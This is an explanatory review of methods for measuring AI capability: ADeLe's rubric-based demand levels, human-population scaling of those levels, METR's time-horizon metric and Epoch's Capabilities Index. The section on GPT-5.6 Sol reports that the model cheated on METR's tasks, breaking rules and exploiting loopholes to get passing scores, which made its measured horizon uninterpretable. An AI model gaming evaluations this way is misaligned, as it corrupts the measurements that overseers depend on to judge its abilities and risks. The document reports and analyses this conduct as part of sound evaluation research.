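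Each rubric describes six levels, from 0 (the item requires none of the ability) to 5+, with three example items for each level. To grade an item, the researchers give it and one rubric to GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, and instruct the model to reason step by step and finish with a whole number from 0 to 5. They repeat this for every rubric. The table shows the grades for three items: a medical question about a 58-year-old man, a question about a Baron Todd and one about population.

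| Scale | Medical question | Baron Todd | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and scan (finding specific elements) | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Verbal comprehension | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Verbal expression | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Identifying relevant information | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Critical thinking processes | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Calibrating knowns and unknowns | 1 | 2 | 1 |
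| Mind modelling and social cognition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Spatio-physical reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge: applied sciences | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge: everyday life | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Knowledge: formal sciences | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Knowledge: natural sciences | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge: social sciences and humanities | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Atypicality | 3 | 3 | 0 |
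| Volume | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A nineteenth number, unguessability, needs no rubric. It is the chance that a guess at the item is wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

The medical question requires graduate-level knowledge of applied science, the category that includes medicine, but only moderate reasoning. If a model has an ability of 3 in applied science and more than 4 in everything else, Zhou and colleagues would predict that it fails this question because it knows too little medicine, a reason that can't be inferred from a percentage score.

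Zhou and colleagues also try to make levels comparable across scales, such as level 4 in logic and level 4 in chemistry, by basing them on how few people would succeed. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. From education statistics, the researchers estimated that each step cut the share of people who could answer by about a factor of ten, and they applied the same factor to the other scales. An item is at level l if 10^l is the smallest power of ten for which a group of that many people would have at least a 95% chance of including someone who succeeds. At level 3, this means that between 0.3% and 3% of people would get the item right. The researchers used this only as a rule of thumb for writing the rubrics and did not check it by testing the items on people. GPT-4o assigns levels using the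 rubrics' descriptions and examples.

### From graded items to an ability

The items come from 20 benchmarks, most of them from papers at the main AI conferences of 2024. They cover 63 tasks, from law-school admission questions to predicting the products of a chemical reaction. After quality checks, 16,108 items remained, with 289,944 grades in total. The model under test answers all the items, and two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mark its answers against the key.

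Most items make several demands at once, so a failure could have several causes. Zhou and colleagues therefore count an item towards a scale only if none of its other demands is higher. The medical question makes demands on 13 scales, but its highest demand is for applied science, at level 5, so it counts towards that scale alone. The population question counts only towards identifying relevant information, at level 2. The question about Baron Todd has three demands tied for highest and counts towards all three scales.

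For each scale, the researchers then calculate the model's share of correct answers at each level and fit a curve to these shares:

P = σ(a(θ − d))

This is the two-parameter IRT model with the demand level d in place of the difficulty b. Because the rubric supplies d, only θ and a are left to estimate, and one model's answers are enough for that. The ability θ is the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time. (Zhou and colleagues calculate it as the area under the curve, which usually comes to nearly the same number and cannot be negative.)

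For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It will fail many items at level 4 and pass some at level 5. It answered 62% of the roughly 3,800 items on this scale correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 items would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3, because the fit uses the success rate at each level and gives the same weight to every level with at least 100 items.

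Estimated abilities above 5, including those of the strongest models, are much less reliable because they depend partly on an assumption. The items stop at level 5+, so the researchers add an artificial data point, an anchor, which assumes that success falls to zero at level 20. The anchor carries half of the total weight in the fit. If a model got 90% of items right at every level from 1 to 5, its answers would not show where its success falls to 50%, so the anchor would largely determine the estimate. A least-squares fit would put the model's ability at about 9.5 with the anchor at level 20, but at about 6.5 with the anchor at level 10.

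### What the benchmarks and models looked like

Researchers can use the grades to check benchmarks before any model answers them. Zhou and colleagues looked for two faults. A benchmark lacks *sensitivity* if its tasks don't cover a good range of levels of the ability it is supposed to measure, and it lacks *specificity* if they also make substantial demands on other abilities.

Many benchmarks demand abilities they aren't meant to measure, and many cover too narrow a range of difficulty. The Civil Service Examination benchmark is meant to measure logical reasoning, but its items make considerable demands on nearly every scale except spatial reasoning and verbal expression, so a model could do badly on it without being bad at logic. TimeQA, TimeDial and TempReason are meant to measure reasoning about time, but their demands fall in a narrow range, so they can't distinguish between models that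 are all far above that range or all far below it. MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, covers a wide range of levels but mixes many abilities. Few items require any understanding of other people's minds or of physical space.

These results weaken the case for the usual practice of averaging several "reasoning" benchmarks into one reasoning score. The average combines different abilities at different levels of demand, so a score of 70% on one collection of benchmarks may reflect less ability than 50% on another.

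The researchers tested 15 language models. Six were OpenAI models, ranging from the small Babbage-002, which got 10% of the items right, to o1, which got 84%. Five were Llama models of different sizes. The other four were small models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, distilled from its much larger R1, which means they were trained on R1's output. OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini and the four DeepSeek models are "reasoning models", which work through a long chain of thought before answering.

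Knowledge depended mainly on model size. The large models did best on the knowledge scales, and distillation into a small model lowered the results considerably. The reasoning models were clearly better at logic and quantitative reasoning, as expected, but also at identifying relevant information and modelling other minds. Only about 300 items counted towards the scale for other minds, so that result could easily change with a better selection. The gains from size also tapered off, with the largest model in both the Llama and DeepSeek families only slightly better than the second largest on nearly all scales. Percentage scores often flatten in this way because a benchmark is running out of hard items, so seeing the same pattern in the abilities is useful evidence that the gains are shrinking, although the anchor affects the highest ability values.

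These models are now old, so the profiles are best read as a demonstration of the method. The version of o1, for example, dates from December 2024, and developers have since replaced it several times. On the project's website, *ADeLe v1.0*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence shows the same 15 profiles and invites other researchers to run the items on their own models and to grade more benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues have since analysed 20 further benchmarks for the *Nature* version, to move the debate from whether language models can reason to how much they reason. Another project, described below, has used the rubrics to grade tests that people had taken, and one proposal would use the scales to classify models under the AI Act.

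### Predicting success on new items

If the levels capture what makes items hard, they should help predict which new items a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of the 15 models, using a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. The only inputs were an item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability.

They compared the predictor based on demands with two predictors that used the text of the question. One was a random forest that used the average of the question's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the meanings of words. The other was an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama, trained to predict success from the full question. For each model whose success was being predicted, training Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor, while training the predictor based on demands took about four seconds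 on a laptop chip.

The researchers scored the predictors by AUROC and calibration error. AUROC is the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item that the model got right than to one it got wrong. It is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0.5 for one that guesses. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, so lower is better. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted towards those with the highest accuracy.

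| New items from... | Measure | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same tasks | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| | Calibration error | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| tasks left out of training | AUROC | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| | Calibration error | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| benchmarks left out of training | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| | Calibration error | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

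On familiar tasks, the trained Llama separated successes from failures as well as the demand levels did. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the demand levels did better, and word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. The results on unfamiliar benchmarks are more useful, since people mostly want to know how a model will do on work it has not been tested on. The model's average accuracy, which developers usually publish, cannot predict which items the model will get right, because it gives every item the same chance of success.

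The advantage was smaller for stronger models. On unfamiliar benchmarks, demand levels reached an AUROC of 0.83 for GPT-4o, against 0.74 for the trained Llama. For o1 the figures were 0.71 and 0.70, though demand levels still had a much lower calibration error (0.02 against 0.10). Zhou and colleagues think predictions are weaker on unfamiliar benchmarks mainly because their data are not diverse enough. The 63 tasks leave out many combinations of demands and include too few very hard items to challenge the strongest models. Until new data fill these gaps, predictions for unfamiliar work will probably stay weaker for models like o1 than for GPT-4o.

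Good predictions also don't show that all 18 scales measure separate abilities. A predictor with only six of the 19 inputs did nearly as well, losing 0.01 to 0.03 on average. Another using only atypicality, volume and unguessability still predicted fairly well, although none of those is a cognitive ability. Some of the predictive power therefore comes from how people wrote the items.

### The reliance on a language model as grader

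Human graders needed 30 to 60 minutes to grade 50 items with one rubric. At that rate, the full set of grades would take about 2,900 to 5,800 hours, and every new benchmark would add more. Using a language model to grade makes the method practical, but all the results depend on how well that model grades.

Zhou and colleagues checked GPT-4o's grades against human grades. They drew 50 items for each of the 18 scales, and three people graded each item. The graders then met to discuss the items on which they differed by two levels or more, and settled the rest by majority vote. The researchers measured agreement with an index called r_WG, which compares the spread of the grades with the spread of random grades. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0.7 is usually considered good. The index averaged 0.83 among the human graders before they met, and 0.86 between their final grades and GPT-4o's.

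This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. On a six-level scale, two graders who differed by one level on every item would still have an r_WG of at least 0.83, even though one level is supposed to mean a tenfold difference in how many people can solve the item. The five human graders also co-wrote the paper, which makes it harder to know whether an outsider would read the rubrics the same way. They acknowledged that some items were beyond their expertise, so the check is probably least reliable at the high levels.

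GPT-4o was one of the 15 models tested, but it also graded the items, marked answers and helped decide which items to remove. Its successes were the easiest to predict. This may not be because it graded the items, since the two text-based predictors didn't use its grades and also did best on GPT-4o. But the researchers had removed items when the two markers disagreed about GPT-4o's answer, which may have made its results less noisy than the other models' results.

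The *Nature* version also reports tests using DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama model as graders, and examines the effect of altering the grades. Comparing graders can show whether the method depends on a particular one. However, language models learn from much the same text and could make the same mistakes, so their agreement can't establish that a grade is right.

The researchers argue that there are no true levels to check the grades against, and that good predictions are another reason to trust the grades. The predictions do show that the grades contain real information about difficulty, but not that each rubric measures the ability in its name. A grader with a general sense that an item is hard might raise its level on several scales at once, and the results would still predict success. Some scales do overlap heavily. The scale for conceptualisation, learning and abstraction has correlations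 above 0.8 with two others. But benchmark authors tend to write items that are difficult in several ways, which could also explain the overlap.

### Tying the levels to the world's population

The rule that each level is ten times rarer than the one below was an assumption. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to replace it with estimates of how many people could solve each item. Hernández-Orallo and Zhou are among the authors. They define the level of an item as

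L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly under exam conditions, and the base B is the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. With B = 10, an item that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, and one that a single person in a thousand can solve is at level 3. (Zhou and colleagues' rule would put an item of that rarity about a level higher. Romero and colleagues also add half a level when they compare the two scales, but this doesn't affect the estimates of B.)

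If researchers could measure p, claims about "human-level" AI would be much clearer. Such claims often compare AI with whoever was easy to recruit, such as students or online workers. A level on this scale would instead refer to everyone, so two tests with different human samples could be compared.

Nobody has given a test to a representative sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues started from five sources that report how often people got each item right:

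- PISA 2009, an international assessment of 15-year-olds
- TIMSS 2003 and 2011, which test school mathematics and science in the fourth and eighth grades
- ICAR, a free collection of reasoning tests
- the 13-item reasoning test of UK Biobank, a large British health study
- ReliabilityBench, a set of 401 items that both people and language models had answered

They used only items without pictures and asked language models to estimate what share of the world's population would answer each one correctly. The prompt contained the item and its answer, a description of the people who took the test and their success rate, and instructions to consider factors such as age, schooling, language and how much people forget after leaving school.

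Nobody can check the estimates for the whole world, so the researchers tested language models on an easier problem with a known answer. They gave each model the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger participants or those from one country, and asked it to estimate the rate for everyone who took the same test. They tried five models and 27 wordings of the prompt.

This worked well on ICAR. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, and the estimates had correlations of 0.92 to 0.98 with the true rates. Using the subgroup's own rate gave an average error of 7 points and a correlation of 0.95. The best models halved the error, although two of the five had lower correlations than the unadjusted rates. On TIMSS, adjustment by language model made the ranking of items worse. The estimates had correlations of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates, compared with about 0.83 for the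 unadjusted rates, and their errors were 12 to 16 points.

TIMSS covers many countries, so it is closer to the problem the researchers ultimately want to solve. They report that errors grew with cultural distance, and warn that the language models have Western and English-speaking biases. Going from schoolchildren in the participating countries to all of humanity is a much bigger step than going from part of a sample to the whole sample, so the errors could be larger still.

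Even the good results on ICAR provide little evidence about high levels. An error of 3 percentage points hardly matters for an item that half of all people can solve. For an item that 0.1% can solve, the same error could raise the estimate to 3.1%, which moves the item from level 3 to level 1.5. A test of the upper levels would need to use items that very few people can solve and measure errors in levels instead of percentage points.

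### Different bases for different abilities

Romero and colleagues next checked whether the base is 10. Each item had two levels, one assigned by a language model using the ADeLe rubrics and one calculated from the estimated success rates. If both were right, an increase of one rubric level would match an increase of one estimated level. The researchers averaged the estimated levels of the items at each rubric level and fitted a straight line to the averages. A slope of m gives a base of 10^m.

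The table shows the results for five groups of scales. The last two columns, calculated from L = −log_B(p), show how rare success would be at level 5 and which level would correspond to one person in eight billion.

| Scales | Base | Success at level 5 | Level for one person in 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1 in 34 million | 6.6 |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 1.4 million | 8.0 |
| *Original assumption* | *10* | *1 in 100,000* | *9.9* |
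| Metacognition | 6.7 | 1 in 13,500 | 12.0 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 3,450 | 14.0 |
| Comprehension and expression | about 1 | no rarer than at level 1 | none |

The same level can therefore mean very different things for different abilities. If these bases are right, a model at level 5 in knowledge is far less exceptional than one at level 5 in attention. Radar charts that place all 18 abilities on one scale are misleading until somebody corrects for this difference.

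The base of about 1 for comprehension is a more serious problem, because it means that going up a level made almost no difference to how many people were expected to succeed. Either the rubric's levels for comprehension don't match how hard the items are for people, or the estimated success rates are wrong. Romero and colleagues instead conclude that the items at high levels are easier than their rubric levels indicate, and suggest moving some of them down. Spatial reasoning also had a base of about 1. For mind modelling, the line sloped the wrong way, probably because there were very few items at levels 3 and 4.

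The bases also may not describe people. The success rates are partly the output of language models, and Romero and colleagues attribute the high base for volume to the difficulty that transformers, the type of program behind these models, have with long inputs. That would explain why AI fails such items, but not why people would. Until a broader human sample is measured directly, the bases are best treated as a sign that a uniform factor of 10 is wrong, not as replacements for it.

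### Whether the scales can saturate

A benchmark saturates when the best models get nearly everything right. Zhou and colleagues present their scales as free from this problem because a demand level can be any positive number. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* quotes the published paper as addressing "saturation and overfitting to specific populations of benchmarks and AI systems". The claim is right in the sense that somebody could extend the scale by writing a description of level 7, but the hardest items still set the test's ceiling.

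The existing items are not difficult enough. Zhou and colleagues concede that very few good items are at level 5 or above, and that the best of the 15 models still had a success rate well above zero there. The 5+ category also groups problems suited to a good graduate student with problems that no specialist has solved. A model much stronger than o1 would fail almost none of the items, so its estimated ability would depend mostly on the curve's anchor at level 20.

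As a remedy, they propose a second rubric, from 5 to 10+, for items rated 5+ on the current one. Existing scores would keep their meaning, and nobody would have to distinguish eleven levels at once. The new items could come from benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from experts.

Grading those items is difficult because it is hard to judge how much reasoning a problem requires without knowing how to solve it. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and a grader who had never heard of it might think the proof was short. A stronger language model could help, but a model good enough to grade the hardest items is likely to be among those the test is supposed to measure.

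The quality checks show how a grader's limits can affect a test. GPT-4o checked the accuracy of every answer key, and the researchers removed items whose key it rated as surely wrong. A person with a computer science background reviewed 50 of these verdicts, agreeing with 32%, disagreeing with 6% and remaining unsure about the other 62%. A model that can't solve a problem can rate a correct answer as wrong, so the filter may well have removed some of the hardest valid items, which the collection most needed.

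Human success rates can define the higher levels only up to a point. With a base of 10, an item that only one person among eight billion can solve is at level 9.9, because log₁₀(8,000,000,000) is about 9.9. The same item is at level 6.6 with a base of 32 and at level 14.0 with a base of 5.1, so changing the base only renumbers the limit. If no living person can solve an item, p is zero and its level is infinite, so the formula gives the same level to a problem just beyond the best living mathematician and to one far beyond everyone.

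In practice, the limit comes much earlier, because at level 5 researchers would have to test about 100,000 people to expect one success and about a million to expect ten. They could extrapolate from the lower levels or imagine a population of a trillion people, but either way they would be guessing the shape of the distribution where they have no data.

The share of people who succeed also depends on the test conditions. UK Biobank allowed two minutes for its 13 questions, and many more people would presumably have answered the last ones correctly if they had been given an hour. So "one person in a thousand" has no fixed meaning unless the definition also states how much time people have and what help they can use.

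The scales are still useful at the levels that have plenty of items. A company that wants to know whether a model can handle a new kind of customer enquiry can grade a few hundred typical enquiries and compare them with the model's profile. For systems that pass nearly everything at level 5, however, the rubrics can't replace harder items with reliable answers. The scale also needs a definition of difficulty that doesn't depend on how many people succeed.

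## Difficulty measured in human working time: METR's time horizon

A task's difficulty can be measured by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. This measure doesn't depend on how many people succeed, and it has no upper limit. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, uses it to measure AI agents, which are language models combined with software that lets them use tools and act over many steps. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. It is not how long the model itself works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the results, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

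### Timing people

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to rewrite parts of a program for testing trading strategies so that they run on a graphics processor, with the aim of making the program 30 times faster. A long task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

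METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks as quickly as they could, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. They made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it is a two-hour task. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no timings.

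Failed attempts don't count towards a task's length, and in the two collections with the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. A "four-hour task" is therefore one that took four hours for the people who completed it, and many professionals might fail at it.

Each agent attempts every task several times, and a program scores the results. If a task has a graded score, Kwa and colleagues convert it to a pass or fail using a threshold based on human performance.

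### From success rates to a horizon

The researchers then fit a curve to each model's results:

P = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the AI model's 50% horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is close to the Rasch model, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. If β were the same for every AI model, it would differ from the Rasch model only in its units. Kwa and colleagues give each AI model its own β, whereas the two-parameter IRT model gives each item its own discrimination.

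More importantly, METR measures difficulty beforehand by timing people, instead of estimating it from the models' answers. One model's results are then enough to place it on the scale, as with ADeLe, but METR's scale has a familiar unit, human working time.

Claude Opus 4.5, a model that the American company Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two values determine β. At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so β(log 289 − log 27) must equal log 4, with times in minutes and natural logarithms. This gives β = 1.386/2.371, or about 0.585. For a 16-hour task, log 289 − log 960 is −1.20, so

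P = σ(0.585 × −1.20) = σ(−0.70) ≈ 0.33

Put another way, each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third.

This decline is slow, and other curves would fall faster. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) considers a curve where an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, so that P = 2^(−t/h). The table compares the two curves for a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes.

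| Task length | METR's logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 10% |
| 40 hours | 22% | 0.3% |

The 50% horizon alone doesn't show whether the model would finish one in five week-long tasks or almost none. The 80% horizon helps estimate success on short tasks, but measuring success on long tasks requires testing the model on them.

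The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. METR looked at how GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This variation flattens the fitted curve, so a large gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can reflect differences between tasks as well as an unreliable model.

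The best-known result is the estimate by Kwa and colleagues that the horizon of the leading models doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3, from 2025, reached 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues trust the doubling rate more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise all the horizons together without changing the rate much.

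### The top of the range

Most tasks in the original suite took people eight hours or less. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. With this suite, Opus 4.5's horizon rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. But only 31 of the tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for five of those.

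The IRT information formula implies that 31 tasks can give only a rough estimate of a model's horizon. Suppose all 31 were exactly at the horizon, the model tried each once, and β was 0.585. The total information would be 31 × 0.585² × 0.25, or about 2.65, which gives a standard error of 0.61 on the logarithmic scale. The 95% interval would run from under a third of the estimate to more than three times it.

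The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a similarly wide interval. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. In January her median guess for the leading model at the end of the year had been 24 hours, and after Opus 4.6 she considered her forecasts much too conservative. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this is because METR can put an upper bound on a model's ability only by using tasks the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available.

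In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected an error in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted parameters from taking extreme values. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. Even a 20% change is small compared with an interval that spans a factor of 12. METR found that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve mostly gave results inside the published intervals, and that the choice of tasks mattered more.

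In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR was right to report a lower bound for a result so close to the limit of what those tasks could measure.

### Cheating and the three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

More long tasks would not have prevented cheating, which here means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole in it to get a passing score. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. METR looks for cheating with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and human reviewers decide whether the flagged cases are cheating.

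METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. As R&D World reports, this gave Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, and the difference depends entirely on the scoring rule. If horizons double every four months, that is a year and a half of progress. Each rule assumes something about what Sol would have done had it followed the instructions. Counting cheating as failure assumes that it couldn't have done the task honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could. Leaving the attempts out assumes that Sol cheated as readily on tasks it could do as on those it couldn't. It also discards evidence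 where there is least of it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that some of the most informative tasks were among those lost.

The first rule makes sense for a company that wants to delegate work, because a faked result is useless to it. Someone assessing danger should be more careful with the 11.3-hour figure, because an agent that cheats on a task may still be able to complete it without cheating, and finding the loophole can take considerable skill.

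### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

METR has since extended the suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new evaluations in November. They include more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

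Models did much worse where the work needed judgment. In one task they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can train a model on programming problems by checking its answers automatically, but automatic checking is much harder for a task like choosing a research direction. A horizon of a week on tasks with checkable answers is therefore poor evidence that a model can do a week of research.

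### Whether human time is the right measure

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes two of the main objections, that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people and that the tasks are unrealistic. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the paper's authors replies that METR needed a measure people could interpret, that such a measure uses data inefficiently, and that the team made about the minimum number of tasks needed for acceptable error bars. The reply explains the number of tasks but doesn't address the choice of people.

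The time horizon depends heavily on whose working time is measured. Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues in METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. AI agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted. If the same ratios applied to all the tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would equal 16 to 58 minutes of an insider's time. METR accepts this and recommends interpreting a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

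METR also acknowledges that the range of tasks is narrow. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer. Horizons in those domains also grew exponentially, but their lengths differed, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Within software, Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their performance on messier and less messy tasks improved at a similar rate. Outside the suite, there is therefore better evidence for the exponential trend than for any particular horizon in hours.

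Many users would find a 50% success rate far too low. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at 99% to resemble those at 50% and 80%, which are similar to each other. A hospital or bank that needs 99% reliability still cannot learn from these trends how long a task it can safely hand over.

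The hardest objection to answer is that human time may not track difficulty for a machine. AI models fail some spatial puzzles that people solve in seconds, and they quickly complete other tasks that would take people a very long time. Within METR's suite the relationship is fairly strong on average, since the logarithm of human time accounts for about 83% of the variation in models' average success. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which uses IRT to estimate difficulty from the AI models' own results, finds that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, though it rises almost linearly elsewhere. A small gain in ability could therefore double a model's horizon nearly four times within that range. The finding gives less reason to doubt the growth above 30 minutes, where the recent models are.

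Data from real work provide another check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A logistic curve through these two rates crosses 50% at a little over two hours, far short of a work week. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon on such work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He calculates that benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, although those estimates are extrapolated from a capability index rather than measured in METR's tests.

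Some of this gap may come from whose time is counted. If the companies' estimates assume researchers who know the code, the contractors' factor of 5 to 18 would explain a good part of the gap, but not all of it. Naam also argues, based on OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October, that progress on real work is much slower than the benchmarks imply. The 50% horizon gives his argument less support. The two success rates in March, 23% and 13%, put that horizon at roughly 50 minutes, so it doubled about every five months between then and October. This is not far from METR's trend, though the estimate is rough because it uses only two points, and the tasks that researchers give to agents may have changed.

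### What a decision-maker can do with it

A decision-maker can compare a time horizon with how long a piece of work takes a person. Epoch AI's capability index gives each model a single score that can be used to rank models, but a five-point difference means little to someone outside the field. Naam reports that five points correspond to about one doubling of the 80% horizon, which is easier to picture.

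METR uses horizons this way when it judges risk. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (interval 75 to 350 minutes). It concluded that the model was a low-risk step up from GPT-5 with regard to automating AI research or copying itself outside human control. The wide interval did not undermine this conclusion, because even 350 minutes is less than a day's work. An interval from 13 to 11,400 hours would not support such a conclusion.

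Measuring difficulty in time also makes forecasts easy to state, though not necessarily reliable. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that the horizon would pass one month of work, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach that length by mid-2027. Anyone planning safeguards around the original dates would then have at least a year less than expected. But a one-month horizon on tasks like METR's wouldn't mean that AI could do a month of an employee's job. METR (2026) also warned in January that people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support.

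Time horizons also don't measure cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tested six models on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, where each 1% gain took human contributors roughly $2,500 of labor. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, and people were still the better value on budgets above a model's horizon.

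## A single score estimated from many models and many benchmarks

METR's tasks can no longer measure the strongest models precisely, because those models fail too few of them. Most benchmarks become too easy in the same way, often within months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, addresses this by combining the results of many benchmarks, old and new, in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index gives each model one score and can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

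*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Google DeepMind paid for the work, and the index ranks its models alongside those of its competitors. Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test because it should capture a broad capability that is useful for many tasks. The calculation assumes that AI models have such a capability, but researchers disagree about whether they do.

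### How the index is calculated

The index predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

S = σ(α(C − D))

Here S is the score, between 0 and 1, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. This is the two-parameter IRT model with a whole benchmark in place of a single item. An AI model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, its slope is steep, and scores rise from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of capability.

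Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete grid would have 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths of the cells were empty. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. It estimates 253 numbers, with about five scores for each. It also adds a penalty for large values, which works like assuming in advance that extreme capabilities and difficulties are unlikely.

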